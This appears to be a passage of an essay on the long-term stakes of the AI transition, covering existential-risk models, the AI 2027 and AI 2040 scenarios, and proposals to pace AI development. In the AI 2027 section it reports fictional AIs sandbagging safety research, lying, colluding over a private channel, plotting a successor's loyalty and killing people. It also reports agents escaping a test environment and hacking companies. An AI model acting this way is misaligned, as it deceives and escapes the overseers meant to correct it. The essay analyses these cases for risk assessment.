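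An AI takeover is even less likely to leave the universe empty, since the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. People who call the takeover bad for the long run therefore have to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to make that comparison has no good reason to refuse others, such as comparing a future led by the United States with one led by China. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility that smaller improvements to the long-term future are worth more than reducing existential risk.

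His case is weakest on the third condition, that an effect should be predictably good or bad. Rulers who lived for thousands of years might cling to their first opinions, or might learn from mistakes that shorter-lived rulers keep repeating. So human lifespans could be one of the most important facts about the future without giving anyone a reason to lengthen or limit them now. Dictatorship meets this condition more easily because its bad effects are fairly clear.

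### Whether this is the most influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought people would soon be able to transform themselves and their descendants, and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

MacAskill argued against this idea in a 2019 forum post and a later paper. He measures a period's influence by how much good someone who cares about the long-term future could do with an extra unit of resources then. If humanity lasts another million years, this is one of 10,000 centuries. If we treat them all alike, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 against this one being the most influential. Making the claim as likely as not would take evidence about 10,000 times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill doubted that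 the arguments were that strong.

He also argued that people's ability to improve the distant future has grown as they have learned more. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help people in the year 10,000 would have had little idea how, and might have done better to leave money to wiser successors. People today may be in a similar position.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis: Reply to MacAskill* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticised both arguments and pointed to ambiguities in the definition of influence. The definition matters because the events of a century could settle a great deal even if each person alive then had little chance to affect the result. If a few companies and governments decided everything, extra money might achieve less than it would have fifty years earlier, when the same people were still open to persuasion.

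The odds also depend on treating all centuries alike, but a century can influence only what comes after it and can't settle what an earlier one has already settled. If each century instead has a 1% chance of settling the future through extinction or lock-in, provided no earlier one has done so, then this century has a 1% chance. Evidence about a hundred times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false would then be enough for even odds. The strength of the evidence depends on AI's actual progress, so METR's measurements are more relevant than any starting assumption.

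MacAskill's later estimate gives the present much more importance than his 2019 argument suggested, but the two are compatible because this century could settle a third of the variance and a later one could settle more. The transition could therefore be a turning point even if Parfit was wrong.

### The hope that AI would end a dangerous period

The transition might also be decisive because it could make civilisation safe afterwards. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a species has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If the species survives this period, risk falls and stays low. Some people hope that superintelligence will bring this about by managing dangers that humans have managed badly.

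Thorstad studies how much depends on that fall in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model, taken from Ord, in which every century is worth the same amount v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If every century carries a 20% risk, the future is worth only four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to only five.

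Now suppose that the risk is 20% this century and falls to a lower level s in every later one. If people survive this century, they gain its value and a long future after it, together worth v ÷ s. The formula becomes

V = v × (1 − r) ÷ s

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected future, in centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1 |
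| 2% | 40 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 20 |

The chance of surviving this century is 80% in every row, so the differences in value come entirely from the risk in later centuries. In the middle row, removing all of this century's risk would raise the value from 40 to 50, while lowering the later risk from 2% to 1% would raise it from 40 to 80. An AI that helped people through the transition but left a 2% risk in every later century would do much less for the long run than one that lowered that risk to 0.1%.

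The dangerous period also has to be short. If the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% per century afterward, the future is worth about 641 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 111 if it lasts ten, and 15 if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to devote almost everything to surviving. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left. A transition that ended the danger within years would easily meet this condition, so the hope depends mostly on how low the risk would fall.

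Later centuries could be worth far more than this one. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum discussion of Thorstad's argument, one commenter points out that civilisation uses only a tiny fraction of the sun's energy and could grow by a factor of a billion or more. If each later century were worth 1,000 present ones, the future would be worth about 3,200 present centuries even with a constant 20% existential risk per century. That would make survival now very valuable, which weakens Thorstad's conclusion. But low risk in later centuries would still matter as much as before, since cutting it to 2% would make the future worth about 12 times as much, and cutting it to 0.1% about 250 times as much.

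### How far the risk could fall

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall that far. People who think it is high today usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk could rise. He examines three things that might reverse this and finds none of them sufficient:

- **Wisdom.** Humanity might become more united and patient. But a world government would represent only twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China. Thorstad thinks that unity would therefore make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far less than the argument needs.
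- **Wealth.** A model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020 has richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that it blames risk on consumption instead of technology, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.
- **Space.** Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the total risk in most estimates. It would do less against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

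He sets AI aside in that paper because the subject would take too long to settle. His doubts about AI come from *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If AI improves slowly and several groups have it, no single AI will become dominant enough to manage every danger.

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* considers an argument for prioritizing existential risk. The argument depends on the risk falling after the present period. For AI to cause that fall, it would have to become able to manage the other dangers, the people or AIs in charge would have to use it for that, and the protection would have to last. If there were five such conditions, each independent and 70% likely, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. The conditions might support one another, though, since an AI able to prevent wars would probably also be good at detecting new diseases.

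The replies to Thorstad give more specific reasons why risk might fall. *Duration of the time of perils* records Shulman's view that extinction risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter. Small local factories would let production recover after a collapse. AI could speed up all of this. But none of these defences would obviously stop a hostile superintelligence, which is the danger that most worries many people who expect a decisive transition.

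The commenter who expects enormous growth also finds it absurd to assume that the risk never falls. Even a constant risk of 0.01% per century would make surviving for ten billion years practically impossible. The commenter points out that engineers often make machines thousands of times safer, and argues that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane. Thorstad replies that endless survival requires the risk to keep falling fast enough. The same condition applies to a series of ever stronger AIs. He wants to see a model of what would make the risk fall.

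Another commenter argues that anyone who thinks risk is unusually high today should not be surprised if it falls. Humanity's long survival shows that risk was low in the past, and most sudden dangers to a person either kill them or pass. Someone who woke up in the 41st century would hardly expect the world to be as dangerous as it is now. But humanity's survival until then would itself be evidence of safety that nobody has today, since the chance of surviving twenty centuries with a 20% risk in each is only about 1%. Risk could also fall but remain too high. Nuclear deterrence has prevented a war between the great powers for decades, but no government has removed the risk of one.

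The surest way to keep risk very low would be a power that could watch for and stop every serious danger, with no rival able to interfere. Such a power would have most of what it needs for lock-in, so much the same AI technology could make civilisation safe or make bad rule permanent. A narrower arrangement might provide safety without that danger, such as a treaty under which AI enforced a ban on a few weapons and had no other authority. MacAskill accepts that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson's warning would still apply unless the parties could stop the enforcer if it began to widen its powers, but could not stop it from enforcing the ban.

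## Hopeful scenarios and what each needs from the transition

Most written accounts of a good future with superintelligence require the transition to go a particular way, and in the best-known one, the outcome depends on a vote by ten people.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, 2025) is a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays about two months behind. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than people. Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to it.

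Safety researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Tools that read its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover during tasks that give no reason for them. Either finding could be a false alarm. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain, and the committee has to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4.

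In one ending of "AI 2027", the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon advises most senior officials. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have controlled their future, though nobody notices at the time. More than two years of new medicines and rising incomes follow before AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

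In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a difference of two people's votes. OpenBrain cuts the private channel between Agent-4's copies, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and returns to AI that reasons in readable English. Agent-4 had made AI research 70 times as fast, while its first replacement makes it only 20 times as fast. To stay ahead of China, the president makes other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

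Even with the slowdown, OpenBrain has superintelligence by April 2028, six months after the vote. By then AIs have written most of the evidence that the AIs are safe, and the researchers know they would discover any mistake too late. So in the hopeful ending, people still face and pass the single test that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

The committee, which has grown to between ten and twenty company executives and government officials, then controls the AIs. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028. By 2030 there are cures for many diseases, a basic income and a world government under American control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the committee could plausibly either give up its power eventually or keep it indefinitely. They think a divided committee offers the most hope, because members who objected to a power grab could appeal to Congress. So this ending requires people to control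 the AI and then restrain those who command it, all within about a year.

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend either of its endings, and it calls the technical assumptions in the hopeful one optimistic. The hopeful ending was also harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. That position could easily have been worse. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only one month behind. Retraining takes OpenBrain about a month in *AI 2027*, which would use up its whole lead in the 2026 scenario.

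### Amodei's compressed century

The scenario in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, needs much less to go right at any one moment. The essay covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies that think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add little.

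His reasoning comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is waiting for something else gains little from more intelligence. Amodei lists what it might be waiting for:

- **The outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
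- **Complexity.** Even a brilliant AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **People.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Most of these limits could loosen with time. AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals. Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that people often made these discoveries long after they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. He predicts that AI could fit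 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

The examples show that someone clever enough could have made some discoveries earlier, but not how many others first needed better instruments. Even if progress were several times slower than predicted, the decade would still be extraordinary. The prediction also doesn't require an intelligence explosion or any one breakthrough, since the malaria vaccine would still work if a cancer drug failed.

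Amodei's scenario is robust partly because he assumes that the AI is aligned and treats misalignment as a separate subject. His essay therefore describes what people might do after a safe transition, but leaves open how they would get through it.

### A ten-year delay by agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is about getting through it. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, which the group calls Plan A. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes how:

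1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make, and track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit.
3. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities, at the same rate and at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts, and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
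5. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. People keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

The plan allows about a decade because a longer delay has its own dangers. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The missing 1.5% of chips could also be enough for a secret intelligence explosion after a little over ten years.

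Life during the delay would still seem fast. In the story, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2033, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Power is much less concentrated than in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Companies have to publish how they train their AIs, which lets rivals in several countries catch up, and each country regulates its own companies.

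The group puts the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if they do. That makes the chance of both adopting it and avoiding catastrophe roughly 4–17%. He has run about a hundred role-playing exercises on the transition, and the ten or so that started from Plan A went much better on average. But those exercises began with both governments wanting a deal, which is one of the least likely parts of the plan.

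There may also be less time than the plan allows. The inspections in the story begin in 2029, but in the July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo put even odds on AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. His group's November forecast moved its comparable milestone to 2027. He now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it, partly because that could start sooner.

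### What happens if the agreement fails

Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the plan could make a failure much worse. The plan holds back software but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold or so by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the plan, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day.

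The plan would let each side destroy the other's chips. America would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival country. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages an attack under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the punishment. If America cheated, China could punish it only by accepting the loss of its own data centres, along with the robots and chip factories that would by then make up most of the economy.

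Davidson leans towards limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could always build more chips later, but if they built the chips first and changed their minds, they would have to persuade people to destroy them. The drawback is that more chips allow larger AIs that reason in readable English, while software progress may come from designs nobody can read. Davidson isn't sure which danger is greater and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

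In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objects that publishing research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He is open to stricter rules if governments become willing to adopt them.

The three hopeful accounts ask for quite different things:

| Scenario | Speed | What has to go right | Whether people can still change the result |
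|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence six months after the vote | One alignment effort under pressure, then restraint by a small committee | Perhaps not after 2028 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Five to ten years of very fast science after powerful AI arrives | Many separate projects, once the AI is safe | Mostly yes |
| *AI 2040* | About ten years of delay | An agreement that holds throughout, then a safe handover | Yes until about 2040, less afterwards |

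### Why a vivid story can still be unlikely

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less probable. Suppose a hopeful story has four turning points: a vote to slow down, the discovery of an AI's lies, a treaty and a fair election. If each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 13% chance. The treaty alone is at least as likely as all four events together, but it can seem more likely when a story explains how it came about.

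Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, though its scenario required the same break in relations plus an invasion.

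A detailed scenario can still represent a large family of futures. Nobody expects data centres in Mongolia in particular, and the 5–20% estimate covers anything resembling Plan A. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, adds that a scenario in which nothing unlikely happens is even more unlikely. Pointing out a surprise in one of these scenarios is therefore a poor objection to it. A better objection shows that a step the rest of the scenario depends on would probably fail, as Davidson does with the threat to destroy chips.

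Scenarios are most useful for finding such steps. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are worth playing even though no real war would follow the script. Writing down who decides what, and when, exposes gaps that phrases like "international cooperation" hide. CFG, a European think tank, uses five scenarios for this purpose. They differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead, and each has two endings. A policy that works in only one of the ten endings is risky because a different one may happen.

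### Proposals to take smaller steps

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, people inside the AI companies asked for ways to slow the transition. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* counted 1,134 signatures, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

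In the wording CNN quotes, the letter's signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN reported this as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down and left open when to use it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments have to prepare in advance, because in an emergency they would have only much worse ways to coordinate.

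Two proposals in November were more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would matter most when progress was fastest. In the earlier example, a two-year intelligence explosion produces eight new systems, one every three months. Waiting two or three months after each system would lengthen the explosion to between 3⅓ and 4 years. With twenty-four monthly systems, the same waits would lengthen it to between 6 and 8 years. The rule would also set a minimum generation time, and by Ord's result, a process with such a minimum can't reach a singularity.

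In the monthly version, each system is only about a third more able than the last, so a company could argue that none of them counts as "much stronger", even though together they multiply ability a thousandfold. To close this loophole, a regulator would have to count all the gains since the last waiting period.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting the size of each step. The Next Web reported on 30 November that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

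Both proposals would turn one large step into several that people could inspect. They would help least against an AI that behaved well until it could take over, unless researchers used the extra time to learn how to identify its goals.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that rivals won't slow down. Suppose two companies get 3 points each if both wait and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline. With an agreement that each side can verify, neither can race alone for long before the other notices and joins in, so the real options become 3 points each or 1 point each.

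The same problem arises between countries. If China were two months behind, as in *AI 2027*, a single 90-day wait would erase America's lead. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese companies build largely on American advances, so slowing America slows China too. That is plausible while people do most of the research, but less so once each country's AIs make their own discoveries.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping dangerous development until it can go ahead safely, while people keep using today's AI. A halt to development can be easier to verify than a limit on its pace. *AI 2027* notes that inspectors can easily confirm that chips are switched off, whereas judging what running chips are doing takes special hardware that both sides trust. But switching chips off would give up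 most of their benefits. A halt that spared today's AI would leave some chips running, so it would still need some way to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, Axios reported in December. The charge is reasonable, since the plan would regulate Amodei's own rivals. The rules might protect today's leaders from competition, because a large company can pay for outside evaluators and wait for months more easily than a new one can. They might still reduce the risk of a takeover by AI, but they could increase the risk of a takeover by people, since fewer companies would be in charge. One remedy is to make the leading companies publish their safety research or, as in *AI 2040*, nearly all of their research.

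Delay would also let people die whom earlier AI would have saved. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people die during a 90-day wait, but only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented count against waiting. Companies could also keep using their existing models for medical research during the wait. If Amodei is right about the limits on biology, much of the time before a cure goes to experiments and trials, which a slightly smarter AI would shorten only a little. Alexander argues that Plan A would still bring a cure for cancer by 2035. Preventable deaths are a much stronger objection to a halt of several decades than to a few three-month waits.

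### Why a prosperous future may still fall short

All of these plans aim to get people through the transition alive and in control. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a civilisation could do this, become rich, free and peaceful, and still miss most of the value it could have had. Based on this argument, MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

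A single moral mistake can outweigh a great deal of success. Some of the most admired societies in history kept slaves, and most of their free citizens saw little wrong with it. A future society might make a similar mistake about digital minds. If most minds were AIs and people treated them badly, human comfort would make up for very little of the harm.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as freedom, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. If there were six factors, a civilisation that scored 80% on each would achieve 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the possible value. One that scored 100% on five and 10% on the sixth would achieve only 10%.

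The result depends on multiplying the six scores. If value is their average instead, the civilisation with one terrible failure still gets 85%. Multiplication seems right for some combinations, since great wealth is worth little to people whose lives contain nothing good. But it seems wrong for others, because a society can waste distant galaxies without spoiling the lives of people on Earth.

Another question is how value grows with resources. If twice as many resources, used well, are always worth twice as much, nearly all the possible value depends on how people use other star systems, and a good life for everyone on Earth adds very little by comparison. If extra resources add less and less value, a flourishing Earth might already achieve most of what is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the second view makes a good future easier to reach only if harms level off in the same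 way. If they don't, even a small share of resources spent on something terrible could outweigh the good done with the rest.

People can also doubt the standard. A future worth 10 out of 100 on this scale might contain no poverty or war, and everyone in it might be glad to be alive. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would call that a triumph and have little reason to risk it for the other 90 points. The argument is strongest for those who accept an impartial standard and think some uses of the universe are many times better than others.

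### Agreement and bargaining

A civilisation with plenty of time might find its own mistakes. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines two ways this could happen. The first is that most people come to share the right values and act on them, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt will happen. Better information can settle factual disputes, but people who agree about the facts can still want different things, and people who know what would be best may prefer something else. If there are no moral truths to discover, there is even less reason to expect people's values to converge. AI advisers could make people more thoughtful, but many might choose advisers who agreed with them.

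They have more hope for bargaining. Suppose one group values life in the Solar System at 100 and distant galaxies at 1, and a second group has the opposite preferences. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5. If the first group takes the Solar System and the second takes the galaxies, each gets 100. A minority that wanted to use the galaxies as well as possible could therefore bring about most of the possible good without persuading anybody else.

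Bargaining fails if one group owns everything, because it has no need to trade. It can also go badly wrong if groups make threats, such as threatening to create suffering minds unless others meet their demands. And some group has to want the best outcome. Even in *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending, the Chinese AI secretly betrays the Chinese people as part of an efficient bargain with the American AI over space.

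This weakens any hope that rests on one success. Aligned superintelligence would solve the problem of control, but it would do whatever its controllers wanted. The committee in *AI 2027* discusses whose interests its AI should serve but mostly avoids answering. It turns to more urgent business while the decision is still open, and two years later rockets are leaving Earth. A winner that removed every rival would also remove the people it might have had to bargain with.

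Defenders of a single success can answer that nothing else matters if people fail to control AI. That is a good reason to put control first, but a weaker reason to accept any means of achieving it, because some means make the later problems harder. The president in the story does this by concentrating half of the world's AI computing power in one company.

### What keeping options open would mean

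MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) looks for actions that help even if nobody yet knows what the best future is. He gives high priority to preventing a dictatorship after human-level AI, since a dictator could end everyone else's search for the best future. He also suggests that the first agreements about the new world should be explicitly temporary.

A treaty on space, for example, could give countries rights to use asteroids for twenty years and then lapse unless they voted to renew it. Those who had gained most would then have to win a vote to keep the treaty, rather than just block a vote to repeal it. They would still have twenty years to grow rich and gather support, so a temporary rule works best when it doesn't let anyone gain the power to make it permanent.

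The same care could apply inside AI companies and governments. *AI 2027* suggests training military AIs to refuse to help with coups, giving rival candidates equal access to AI advice, and letting every member of the committee read the others' conversations with the AI. These measures are easy to adopt while several groups share power. But a single group in command of the AI can remove them, so they have to be in place before the AI is strong enough to protect its commanders from everyone else.

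Keeping options open carries risks. *AI 2040* keeps its progress reversible by putting most of the modern economy where a foreign rival can destroy it, and a country that delays settling space may lose its place to one that doesn't. Davidson's argument for starting with limits on chips suggests that when the evidence is unclear, the first policy to try is the one that would be easier to abandon. Officials could apply the same rule to much smaller decisions, such as whether to let AI handle a city's planning applications. They could keep enough trained staff to take the work back, and run the office without the AI for a week each year to check that the staff can still do it.
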